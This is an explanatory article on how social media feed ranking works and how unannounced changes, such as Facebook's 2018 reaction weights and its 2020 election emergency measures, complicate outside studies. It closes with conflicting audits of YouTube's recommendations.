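# How changing feed algorithms complicate outside audits and studies of their effects

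## How a feed is ranked and what can change in it

A social media feed is the stream of posts or videos that appears when a person opens an app such as Facebook, TikTok or X. In the 2000s most feeds listed new posts from the accounts a user followed. As people followed more accounts, the lists grew too long to read, and by 2016 Instagram's users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Platforms turned to recommender systems, software that chooses and orders the posts or videos a user sees. Twitter, now called X, introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Researchers, journalists and regulators have since tried to work out how ranking affects politics, news and users.

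Most researchers who study feeds work outside the companies, whose engineers change the ranking constantly and announce few of the changes. The product keeps its name, so "the Facebook algorithm" refers to different systems in a paper about 2018 and a paper about 2021. Such a name can be ambiguous even on a single day, since X alone has two main feeds (R Street Institute, 2025).

### From inventory to feed

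Narayanan (2023) explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that a large platform's "algorithm" is a suite of algorithms working closely together. Details differ between companies, but the process has roughly four stages: gathering candidate posts, scoring them, filtering them, and mixing in advertisements and other modules.

Gathering starts from the inventory, which is all the posts available to a user before ranking. On Facebook in 2023, the inventory was still mostly updates from friends and pages the user followed, while on YouTube it could include almost any video. Scoring every post would slow the app down, so a fast, fairly crude selection first cuts the inventory to a few hundred candidates. Posts cut at this stage never appear in the feed, even if they would have scored well.

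Scoring posts is the most sophisticated part of ranking a feed. A platform may want people to log in on more days, but it cannot rank directly for that. Eckles (2021) explains why in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Logging in is something a user does, not a property of any one post, and just 100 posts can be ordered in more than 10^156 ways. Platforms therefore simplify the problem by using statistical models to estimate how likely the viewer is to like, reply to, share or hide each post. The models learn from records of what people saw and what they did next.

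Filtering removes posts that break the platform's rules, pushes down posts that nearly break them, and splits up long runs of posts from the same account. It happens at more than one point. *Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, describes a typical pipeline that removes rule-breaking posts before it selects candidates and reshuffles the list for variety after scoring.

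Last, the platform inserts advertisements and modules such as suggested accounts to follow, which have their own ranking systems. An outside observer recording the screen therefore captures the combined output of several systems, and identifying which one produced a given result takes some care.

### The scoring formula

Written out in general form, a post's score is

score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) × m₁ × m₂ × …

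Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like. Each w is a ranking weight, which sets how much that reaction counts towards the score. Each m is a factor that adjusts the score later, such as 0.5 to halve the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow. Weights can be negative, and Eckles says that hiding a post and unfollowing its author usually count against it. Managers sometimes choose the weights by judgement, but more often they rely on A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a service and compare the results.

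Suppose a viewer has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. The same viewer is less likely to like post B (0.04) but more likely to reply to it (0.03).

| Settings | Post A | Post B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like weight 1, reply weight 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | A |
| Like weight 1, reply weight 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 | B |
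| As above, with B halved because the viewer does not follow its author | 0.20 | 0.34 × 0.5 = 0.17 | A |

Whether a higher reply weight puts B on top can depend on the halving. B overtakes A once the reply weight passes 3 if there is no halving, but the weight must pass 16 if there is. Someone who knew only that a platform had raised its reply weight from 1 to 10 could not say which of these two posts would come first. The effect of changing any ranking lever, meaning any component a platform can change to alter what a feed shows, depends on the other settings in the same way.

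### What can change

A new weight is the easiest change to describe because it is a single number, but the models that estimate the probabilities matter just as much. Platforms retrain these models on recent user behaviour, which can reorder a feed even when no weight changes. If the estimate of B's reply probability falls from 0.03 to 0.015, B's score in the second row of the table drops from 0.34 to 0.19, just below A's. Occasionally a company changes what its models predict. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, which led to many misleading thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time.

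Adding new sources of posts changes what the formula ranks. Narayanan describes Facebook and Instagram in the early 2020s as partway through a shift from posts that spread through a user's network to posts that the system picks from anywhere. In 2022 Instagram reversed some of its changes after users protested. A researcher collecting data that summer could have recorded the feed before the changes, while they were in place, or after the reversal.

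Small changes to a filter can have disproportionately large effects. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and then lowered the chance that each user would see it. A 10% reduction barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% reduction cut it tenfold. This is a toy model, and Narayanan attaches no importance to the exact figures, but it illustrates how reach can drop sharply past a threshold. Where spread depends on resharing, a small, unannounced adjustment could therefore matter more than a large, widely reported one.

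Some changes are temporary, such as the emergency "break-glass" measures Facebook applied to its feed around the 2020 US election. Others reach only some users, because platforms run many A/B tests at once and sometimes add a little random noise to the scores. In the run-up to the 2012 US election, one routine Facebook test gave more than a million Americans a feed that ranked established news outlets higher. Eckles reports a preliminary analysis which found that this feed raised political knowledge and turnout. An outsider who happened to recruit people from that group would have measured a feed that most Americans did not have. The term "production system" means the version serving real users at a given moment, as opposed to published code or documentation, though several versions may be in production at once.

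Interface changes can alter what people notice without changing the order of posts. A platform can shrink several photos into one block, show each at full size, or open the comments under a post by default. In 2011, Facebook's desktop site added a second, chronological feed called Ticker, which ran alongside the main one for some time.

A feed can also change while its code stays the same. An election brings more political posts into the inventory, the set of posts available to rank. Users follow and unfollow accounts, publishers adjust what they write to match what has recently done well, and the models keep learning from the results. Eckles describes this as a loop in which the inventory shapes the ranked feed, the feed shapes behaviour, and behaviour shapes the next inventory. An audit that finds more political content in October than in June may have detected a change in the ranking system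 or only a change in what people were posting.

### Facebook's 2018 change and the "angry" reaction

Leaked documents make changes to Facebook's ranking in these years unusually easy to date. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that News Feed, its main feed, would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He said research had linked passive viewing to lower well-being. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less public motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

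The new metric was called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Facebook put the first version together in a little over a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN Business report based on documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries and combined their answers with its own experiments. At launch, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. In practice, "significant" meant at least five tokens (roughly, words) or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. Facebook could multiply the total by a factor for the relationship between the people involved, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The two news reports agree on most of this, but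 Metz puts an RSVP to an event at 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz put it at 30.

Narayanan reconstructed the matching ranking formula from the same leak. Like the formula above, it multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by that reaction's weight, and it adjusts for how close the viewer is to the person posting.

In early 2018, Facebook began giving the "angry" reaction, along with every other reaction emoji, five times the weight of a like. All the reactions still carried equal weight in December 2019. At some point before September 2020, Facebook cut "angry" to 1.5. On 31 July 2020, staff proposed zero, after discussing with the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. According to an internal post of 15 September, Facebook planned to make the change around 1 October and to add a filter that would stop counting deleted comments and single-character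 comments. The weight of "angry" thus fell from 5 to zero within three years, and someone studying outrage on Facebook would need to know which weight applied during the period their data covers.

Knowing the weight of "angry" would still not be enough, because lowering one weight raises the relative importance of all the others, as in the two-post table. In 2020 Facebook also lowered the weight of a reshare to 1.5. (Narayanan gives the earlier figure as 30 for reshares in general, whereas the launch document that Metz describes reserves 30 for "significant" ones.) Comments kept a high weight through at least the first half of 2020. Narayanan suspects that this helped posts written to provoke quarrels in the comments, so an attempt to calm the feed may have had the opposite effect. Nobody outside the company can confirm that without further documents.

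The feed also varied by country and by subject. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing its number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had identified 11 countries where it balanced MSI with more video. In the spring of 2020 it reduced a component called "downstream MSI" for civic and health posts only. This component had promoted posts that people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on. A finding about Facebook's feed in May 2020 could therefore be true of posts about recipes but not of posts about vaccines.

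Even Facebook's own findings on MSI are hard to reconcile. Citing tests from August 2018, Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell while the drop in comments slowed. Metz cites a November 2019 research note in which Facebook staff credited MSI with increases in several measures through 2018, including the time users spent looking at their News Feeds. Both may be right, since time on the platform and time in the feed are different measures, but together they make it hard to give a single answer about what the 2018 change did.

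### Audit methods and three kinds of trouble

Outsiders can study such a system in several ways. In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts imitate users and record what the platform recommends to them. Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), cited by Eckles, ran eight such accounts on Twitter and found fewer links to outside websites in the ranked feed than in the roughly chronological one. A code-level audit examines a recommender's source code, which has become possible for parts of X's system. In data-donation studies, volunteers let researchers collect what their own feeds contain. In surveys and diaries, people report what they remember seeing. In a randomized experiment, researchers or the platform randomly assign users to different feeds and compare them with a control condition. The control condition is what the comparison group receives, usually the platform's ordinary feed.

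Each method has limits. Eckles doubts that code alone would help much, because a complete ranking system can have billions of learned parameters that even its own engineers find hard to interpret. Sock puppets are slow to build, and platforms try to detect and remove them. Howard and colleagues make a more basic distinction between methods that manipulate something and methods that only observe or ask. Observing and asking can show what people see, but on their own they seldom show why.

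Before-and-after comparisons of a ranking change are open to confounding, the mixing of the effect under study with the effect of something else that changed or differed at the same time. Hagey and Horwitz quote a finding by Constella Intelligence, a digital-risk company, that the share of insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish social and political debate rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017. Facebook launched its new ranking, MSI, during those months, but Spain was also living through the aftermath of a constitutional crisis, so we cannot tell how much of the rise came from each. Publishers' traffic figures have a milder version of the problem. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic compared with the previous six months, ABC News 12% and Breitbart 46%. Facebook had warned that publishers would lose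 out, so the new ranking very likely explains some of these losses, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much.

Randomization deals with confounding well, because an election or a news story reaches both groups. It gives a study internal validity, meaning that the study correctly measured the effect of what it compared in the setting it studied. But it can't prevent that setting from changing afterward. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, named this problem in *The Limited Value of Non-Replicable Field Experiments in Contexts With Low Temporal Validity* (2019). Temporal validity is how long a finding remains true of the system it describes, and even an experiment with perfect internal validity can have very little of it.

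Publication delays make this worse. Howard and colleagues note that platforms' latest developments may take two to five years to appear in academic work. A careful study of the feed in early 2018, published three years later, would have described an "angry" weight of 5, although the weight had since dropped to 0.

### A date and an alternative

Any claim about the effect of a ranking system compares the feed people had with another they might have had. The claim needs a date to identify the first feed, and it has no definite meaning unless it also specifies the alternative. The Facebook test of 2012 compared the ordinary feed with a version that gave more prominence to hard news. In 2018, Facebook tested moving some users to a chronological feed, which shows posts newest first, usually only from accounts the user follows. Those users saw far more spam and other likely "bad" content and hid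 many more posts, yet they also spent more time on Facebook and brought in more revenue. Both tests measured an effect of ranking, but they were run in different years with different alternatives, so neither result can substitute for the other.

Chronological order, the usual alternative, is also an algorithm, though people often treat it as the feed with the algorithm switched off. Howard and colleagues point out that it favours accounts that post often and accounts in nearby time zones. It also leaves already popular accounts with their advantage. TikTok and YouTube have no obvious default order to return to, and Eckles warned the senators that writing one baseline into law could lead to absurd results on such platforms. (Eckles, then a consultant to Twitter and previously employed by Facebook, disclosed both ties, but the argument does not depend on them.) An essay on amplification from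 the Knight First Amendment Institute adds a political objection. If "amplification" means any departure from a baseline feed, then whatever the baseline promotes counts as neutral and escapes scrutiny.

The result of comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one also depends on how long the comparison runs. Eckles gives the example of a relative whose politics the user dislikes, and who posts about both elections and fishing. A ranked feed would show mostly the fishing posts, while a chronological feed would show everything, so a researcher who looked after one day would conclude that ranking hides opposing views. But after a few months of the chronological feed, the user may have unfollowed the relative, and that feed would then contain less opposing opinion than the ranked one did.

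The effect of changing a feed also depends on how many people switch. When a platform moves a small group to a chronological feed, politicians and publishers keep writing for the ranked feed that everyone else still has. If the whole platform switched, they would change what they post and when. Twitter's researchers acknowledged a version of this problem in a long-running experiment, which found that politicians reached more people under ranking than under chronological order. Eckles told the subcommittee that such results might well disappear or reverse once everyone had adjusted.

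## Facebook in 2020: the comparison feed changed during an experiment

In May 2015 *Science* published a study in which Eytan Bakshy and colleagues at Facebook asked whether News Feed hid opposing political views from its users. They examined about 10 million Americans who had stated their politics on their profiles. Ranking filtered what these people saw along political lines, but the effect was modest compared with that of their own choices of friends and reading. On 21 April, after Bakshy's team had finished its analysis but before the study was published, Facebook announced three major changes to News Feed. One was meant to ensure that people saw posts from "the friends you care about". People often share their politics with their closest friends, so this change may well have strengthened the filtering.

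Bakshy's team finished measuring Facebook's feed before it changed. In 2020, a larger group of researchers ran an experiment on Facebook during the US presidential election, and the company changed the feed while they were still measuring it.

### The experiment of autumn 2020

The experiment was part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a joint project of 17 outside academics and Meta, as the company that owns both platforms is now called. According to *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), Meta paid the costs, recruited most of the participants and collected the data from its platforms. The academics were not paid to take part and had the final say over the papers.

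Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested the effect of switching ranking off. In August 2020 Meta placed invitations at the top of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. Adult US users who agreed to take part answered surveys and let the researchers record their activity. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw a chronological feed, while the control group kept the platform's ranked feed. The researchers registered in advance their predictions that the chronological feed would reduce polarization but also leave people less informed about the campaign and less active in politics, as Iyer explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023).

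The chronological feed changed what people saw. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Sources that shared the user's politics supplied 48.1% of content instead of 53.7%, and sources from the other side supplied 18.7% instead of 20.7%. Friends and politically moderate sources made up the difference. People also spent much less time on the platforms, and some of that time went to TikTok and YouTube.

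After up to three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in issue polarization (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarization (how much they dislike the other party) or political knowledge. The results did not support predictions that a chronological feed would make people less polarized or less informed.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed the result in July 2023 as further evidence that the platforms' key features do not, on their own, cause harmful affective polarization. But Joshua Tucker, who co-led the academic team, told reporters that the same study in another period or country might have come out differently. Stars and Stripes, which reported both remarks, also quoted an objection from Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower. She noted that Meta had put some of its most aggressive election protections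 in place before the vote and withdrawn many of them afterwards. Fourteen months later, outside researchers tried to quantify the problem she had raised.

### What Facebook changed during those three months

Clegg had told a newspaper on 22 September 2020, two days before the experiment began, that Facebook had contingency plans for the election and would not discuss them. Most of what the public has since learned about these break-glass measures comes from leaked documents, investigative journalism and a draft memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol (January 6th Select Committee, 2023). The staff count 63 measures, while Jeff Horwitz counts 64 in his book *Broken Code*.

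Some of the measures lowered a post's position in the feed. Under "proportional demotion", for example, a post with a 5% predicted chance of being hate speech was meant to lose 5% of its prominence. Other measures changed which groups and pages Facebook recommended, how many people one user could invite to a group, or whether anyone could comment on a post. The table gives the dates of six measures, taken from the committee staff's memo and the timeline that González-Bailón and colleagues built from the memo and other public sources.

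| Measure | Began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | 4 October | Stayed in place |
| "Virality circuit breaker" for links to new or unfamiliar websites | 9 October | Wound down from 1 to 10 December |
| Proportional demotion of hate speech | 20 October | Ended 3 December, restarted 6 January |
| Demote posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | Ended 30 November, restarted in January for other claims |
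| Demote posts with at least a 50% predicted chance of being hate speech | 5 November | Made permanent on 9 December with a 70% threshold |
| Demote low-quality news and promote high-quality news | 7 November | Ended 10 December, restarted 13 January |

Facebook introduced many of the measures in steps. It set proportional demotion of hate speech to 25% on 20 October, 50% on 22 October and 100% on 28 October. It is unclear whether these percentages refer to the strength of the demotion or to the share of users who received it. If they refer to users, the demotion could have applied to some people in the control group and not others on the same day.

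After polling day, false claims of fraud multiplied, and by some counts violence and incitement on the platform rose by as much as 45%. Facebook responded with a second batch of measures. The one most relevant to untrustworthy news used an internal score for publishers, called "news ecosystem quality", to rank low-scoring outlets lower in the feed and high-scoring ones higher.

By the start of December, the company's figures for violent incitement were back to pre-election levels, and it set 8 December as the target date for withdrawing the measures. According to the committee staff, it withdrew at least 34 of the 63 after that date. An Associated Press report on an internal spreadsheet, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), gives a lower figure of as many as 22, though the two counts may not cover the same list. Staff turned off three measures too early by mistake, and the company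 decided that restoring them was not worth the risk. It never ended several others, so Facebook did not return to its September feed after the emergency.

One change went in the opposite direction. Horwitz reports that a system for deleting or restricting prominent posts that broke the rules failed in early November. By the time engineers understood the error in mid-January, the system had let through 3,100 highly viral posts. This accidental failure also altered the control group's feed.

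The academics later asked Meta for more detail about the measures. Meta refused, saying that publicity could help adversaries and make the measures less effective in future.

### An outside estimate of the effect

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the paper by Guess and colleagues did not report the break-glass measures. They worried that its readers would wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

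To estimate how much the feed had changed, they used a dataset Meta had given researchers, which records how often Facebook users saw particular links. They classified more than a thousand news outlets using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades factual reporting, and counted a grade of "mixed" or lower as untrustworthy. They then tracked weekly views of links to these outlets for about a year around the experiment. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower in relative terms than at other times. A share of 10%, for example, would drop to 7.6%. Ratings from NewsGuard, another rating service, gave similar results.

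Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of untrustworthy content differs from the experiment's and that the period of the drop does not match the experiment's dates. They also suspect that election misinformation surged that autumn, in which case ranking may have suppressed more than 24% of it.

According to the committee memo, the measure against low-quality news was on from 7 November to 10 December and again from 13 January to 16 February, which covers 69 of the 126 days when the share of untrustworthy news was low. Either the measure had a much stronger effect on the days it was running, or something else kept the share down in between. A commentary published by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, dates the return to the old algorithm to March 2021, which fits the view counts better than it fits the memo.

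In a 2023 paper, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied Facebook's promotion of credible news after the election, and their results suggest that it had very little effect. Bagchi and colleagues consider this compatible with their own analysis, because Bandy and Diakopoulos tracked total referrals and five prominent outlets, while Bagchi's team measured average views per article across many more sources.

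González-Bailón and colleagues had far richer data, covering about a billion posts that US adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Among posts with 100 or more reshares, those that fact-checkers rated false drew about 50 million views a day at the start of July and almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the vote, fell again in the second half of November, and rose as Facebook withdrew its emergency "break-glass" measures. This pattern is hard to explain without Facebook's interventions, since misinformation would normally increase as an election approaches. But the decline began in July, three months before the first break-glass measure in the table, so those measures cannot account for all of it. The researchers think Facebook was tightening its moderation generally, but they say their observational data cannot establish the cause.

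They also counted posts from untrustworthy sources, meaning pages, groups and websites with at least two items that fact-checkers had rated false. What Guess and colleagues measured is closer to this count than to the count of individual false posts. Posts from untrustworthy sources declined less steeply before the election and recovered towards the end of November, while the measure against low-quality news was still in place. These figures are numbers of posts, not shares of what people saw, so they do not directly contradict the 24% estimate. But they make it risky to treat the collapse in individual false posts as a guide to what the experiment measured.

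### How much of the gap the measures could explain

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is the two-thirds increase above expressed as a decrease. Bagchi and colleagues say that the temporary measures may explain a considerable portion of the gap, but they don't estimate how much. Treating their 24% as the effect of the measures on the ranked feed allows a rough estimate.

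With the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content indexed to 100, the ranked feed's share averaged 59.1 over the experiment. If the measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole period, it would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76 = 77.8 without them, or about 22% below the chronological feed's.

The measures did not run for the whole period, however. The experiment lasted 91 days, of which 51 fell on or after 3 November. If the cut applied only on those 51 days, the ranked feed's average was its ordinary level multiplied by

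40/91 + (51/91 × 0.76) = 0.865

The ordinary level was then 59.1 ÷ 0.865 = 68.3, and the ordinary gap about 32%. In general, if the cut applied for a fraction f of the experiment,

ordinary gap = 1 − 0.591 ÷ (1 − 0.24f)

| When the 24% cut applied | Days out of 91 | Ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 41% |
| 7 November to 10 December (the low-quality news measure) | 34 | 35% |
| From 3 November (the start of the fall in views) | 51 | 32% |
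| 9 October to 10 December (the main run of break-glass measures) | 63 | 29% |
| Throughout | 91 | 22% |

By these figures, the measures account for between a seventh and nearly half of the gap, but the ranked feed still has less untrustworthy content in every row. To account for the whole gap, measures that began on 3 November would have had to cut the untrustworthy share by 73%, about three times the fall in the view counts. Even if the measure against low-quality news had removed every untrustworthy post during its 34 days, it could not have produced the whole gap.

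This calculation is only an illustration, because it depends on assumptions that nobody has been able to check. It assumes that people saw the same amount of content every day. It also assumes that the amounts of "untrustworthy" content under the two teams' definitions rise and fall together, although Guess and colleagues counted all posts from offending sources and Bagchi and colleagues counted only news links with at least 100 shares. Finally, it attributes the entire 24% change to ranking. If publishers or users also posted different things after the election, Facebook's measures had a smaller effect, and the ordinary gap was closer to 41%.

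The calculation also assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological group's feed, which is unlikely. Although demoting a post does not move it in a feed sorted by time, the friends whose posts filled that feed were still using ranked feeds, which Iyer lists as a limitation of the original experiment. If Facebook showed a dubious article to fewer of those friends, fewer could share it, and it would have appeared less often in chronological feeds. Comment freezes and limits on group invitations would also have affected both experimental groups. If the measures did reduce untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, it would ordinarily have held more than the experiment recorded, and the table understates the ordinary gap. For example, if the measures cut the chronological feed's share of such content by 10% throughout, the 22% in the last row would become 30%.

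### The replies

The experiment's team replied that the study is still internally valid and that its result concerns the feed as it was then. The first point is correct because Meta assigned people to the two groups at random, so the comparison correctly measured the difference between a chronological feed and whatever default feed Facebook served over those 91 days.

The second point is also correct, but it did not help readers much in 2023, because the paper did not tell them how unusual the feed had been during the study. Guess and colleagues had warned that results might differ if researchers replaced the existing algorithm with another ranking system, but that caveat concerns the treatment group's feed. The problem was with the control group's feed, which readers could easily mistake for Facebook's everyday ranking.

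In September 2024, *Science* editors Thorp and Vinson (2024) wrote in *Context matters in social media* that the studies showed how complicated such research is and how much more attention it needs. They described the default algorithm as arranging posts in the way most likely to keep people on the site. That is a fair summary of Facebook's usual aim but a poor description of Facebook in November 2020, when the company had accepted slower growth to limit the spread of some viral posts.

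According to the ADM+S Centre, Meta told the journal that it had made the changes clear to the researchers at the time and that it stood by Clegg's statements. This is compatible with its later refusal to give the academics details, since they could have known that emergency measures existed without knowing when each one ran or how strong it was. Exactly what they knew in autumn 2020 remains unclear.

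The argument resumed in *PNAS* in November 2025. Krause and colleagues had written that recent research let companies control how variables were coded, and that platforms invested in such work to clear themselves of blame. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected both descriptions but agreed that companies have too much power over data. Both were members of the academic team and co-authored the 2023 study.

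*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* then repeated the criticism in two parts. One is that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers produce findings that others cannot replicate, and that failing to disclose this reliance hampers peer review. González-Bailón and colleagues did use Meta's software to decide which posts were political and which users were liberal or conservative, but they disclosed this and reported the software's error rates. Some of those rates are high. For example, the software correctly identified only 30% of the people who called themselves moderates.

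The other part of the complaint is that Meta deliberately changed its algorithm during data collection and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned it. The complaint about the omission is fair for the chronological-feed experiment but not for the project as a whole, because the 2024 paper on misinformation makes the break-glass measures one of its main subjects. The committee staff trace the measures to fears about the election, which Facebook began preparing for more than a year ahead, before the research project existed. There is no good reason to think the company introduced them to influence the study. Bagchi and colleagues worry more generally that a platform that knows it is being studied could adjust its feed to look better. An outsider would struggle to rule this out, because platforms do not register their changes the way researchers register their plans in advance.

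### Which claims survive

The finding about untrustworthy content still holds for autumn 2020, when people with Facebook's ranked feed saw a smaller share of it over three months than people with a chronological feed. Under Facebook's ordinary ranking that year, the difference would probably have been in the same direction but smaller. The Instagram half of the experiment slightly supports this, because Guess and colleagues report more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed there too, and most of the measures in the committee's list concerned Facebook's own groups, pages and news feed. But Iyer describes the Instagram difference as statistically insignificant, so it is weak evidence.

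The measures probably had the opposite effect on the comparison of uncivil content, making the difference between the feeds smaller. The chronological feed contained just over half as much uncivil content as the ranked feed, but Facebook was then demoting hate speech and incitement more heavily than usual. With ordinary ranking, the control group would presumably have seen more incivility. An emergency change can therefore exaggerate one result of an experiment and understate another.

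This matters for the most widely quoted finding, the lack of any effect on attitudes. That finding stands for the comparison that Guess and colleagues made, but whether it would hold for the ordinary feed depends on what moves people's attitudes. If untrustworthy news polarizes them, the experiment tested an unusually large contrast and still found no effect, which strengthens the case that ranking matters little. If incivility polarizes them, the contrast was unusually small, and the experiment could have missed an effect that the ordinary feed has. Researchers cannot tell from the data which is the case. Bagchi and colleagues suggest only that some of the other results might not replicate, and offer no evidence that the result on attitudes is wrong.

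Even without the break-glass measures, this design was too limited to support the broader conclusion that algorithms may not be a root cause of polarization. Tucker himself said that a three-month switch could not show what the world would have been like without 10 to 15 years of social media. The experiment also could not detect how ranking changes what people choose to post, a limitation that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises. A later experiment on X had a different result for political attitudes.

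Little of this applies to Facebook's feed today. In 2020, apart from advertisements, the feed could show only posts from a user's friends and from the groups and pages the user followed. By 2024, González-Bailón and colleagues described the company as trying to copy TikTok's recommendations, which depend much less on whom a person knows. Outsiders also cannot simply extend the view counts to see what happened next, because by September 2024 Facebook had not updated the dataset behind them for two years.

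Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, doubts that anyone could repeat the experiment, because Meta has changed since it agreed to take part and the conditions of 2020 will not return. He argues that if researchers cannot apply the findings to another time, the study's rigour is "beautiful" but "not scientific". That seems too harsh, since a precise measurement of one feed in one autumn is still useful. If Meta had released a dated list of the break-glass measures, they would have made that measurement more informative, because researchers could have compared the groups before and after each change.

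### Other experiments in the same months

The project ran several experiments that autumn, all while Facebook's feed was changing. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but their polarization did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment, which included 23,377 users and ran on the same dates as the chronological-feed experiment. The researchers cut users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

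These three experiments each changed something different, but in all of them the comparison group used Facebook's default feed during the same election, while the same emergency measures were switched on and off. The results are therefore not three fully independent confirmations that Facebook's feed does not polarize people. If the default feed was less inflammatory than usual in that period, all three experiments would have missed any polarizing effect of the usual feed.

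In a fourth experiment, researchers paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks. The study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Meta deactivated the accounts from 23 September and restored them on 4 November, one day before the first post-election measures in the table. The comparison group had therefore used a feed with the October measures but without the later demotion of low-quality news. Iyer reports that leaving Facebook made people slightly worse at recognizing recent news events and possibly slightly better at spotting false claims. Polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on each platform, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. This result makes it less likely that the post-election measures alone explain the project's null results on polarization. However, the experiment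 cannot isolate the effect of ranking, because people who left Facebook also gave up their friends' posts, their groups and the advertisements.

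## YouTube since 2019: conflicting audits and two explanations for them

Several teams have audited YouTube's recommender system from outside, and they disagree about whether it leads viewers towards extreme videos. YouTube made many changes to the system in 2019, so the teams did not all audit the same version. They also used different methods, and either difference could explain why their findings conflict.

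In March 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *The New York Times* that YouTube kept people watching by recommending ever more extreme videos. The suspicion became widely known with her article, but most of the evidence was then anecdotal. Two 2019 studies reached opposite conclusions, and researchers still cite them as the two sides of the argument.

### Two studies from 2019

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) examined 349 channels. It sorted 281 into three communities: the "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects; the "alt-lite", nationalists who deny being white supremacists; and the "alt-right", who embrace white supremacy. The other 68 were ordinary media channels.

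The study first tracked people who left comments. Of those who commented only on videos from the two milder communities in 2017, about 12% commented on alt-right videos the next year, compared with about 5% of those who commented only on videos from media channels. This suggests that some viewers were moving towards extreme content, but it doesn't show why.

To examine the recommender itself, the team collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 without logging in. They then simulated a viewer who starts on one channel and follows five recommendations in a row. A viewer who started from the alt-lite had about a 4% chance of coming across the alt-right by following YouTube's channel recommendations, and about a 0.05% chance by following its video recommendations. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that recommendations made alt-right channels discoverable, but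 warned that they had seen only a "time slice" of a constantly changing system, which might have promoted the alt-right more widely in the past.

Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), in *Algorithmic Extremism*, came to the opposite conclusion that December. They recorded daily which videos YouTube recommended to an anonymous visitor alongside the videos of 816 political channels. From this they estimated impressions, the number of times viewers of video A saw a recommendation for video B:

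impressions = (share of A's recommendations that point to B) × (A's views) × 10

Ledwich and Zaitsev counted ten recommendations per view, so if a tenth of channel A's recommendations point to channel B and A has 1,000 views, B receives 1,000 impressions. When they added up impressions by category, more went from fringe channels to mainstream ones than the other way. Conspiracy channels, for example, sent 5.5 million more impressions to a right-wing category dominated by Fox News than they received from it. White-nationalist channels received almost no impressions from any category. Ledwich and Zaitsev rejected three common claims about radicalization on YouTube and partly accepted a fourth, that recommendations keep viewers among similar videos.

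The two teams' findings differ less than their conclusions. The 4% figure comes from recommended channels, whereas Ledwich and Zaitsev studied recommended videos. On recommended videos, both teams found almost no route to the most extreme channels. Horta Ribeiro's team also asked a different question, whether a viewer could reach the alt-right at all, while Ledwich and Zaitsev asked which way most recommendations pointed. A few viewers can reach the alt-right while the net flow of recommendations runs towards Fox News.

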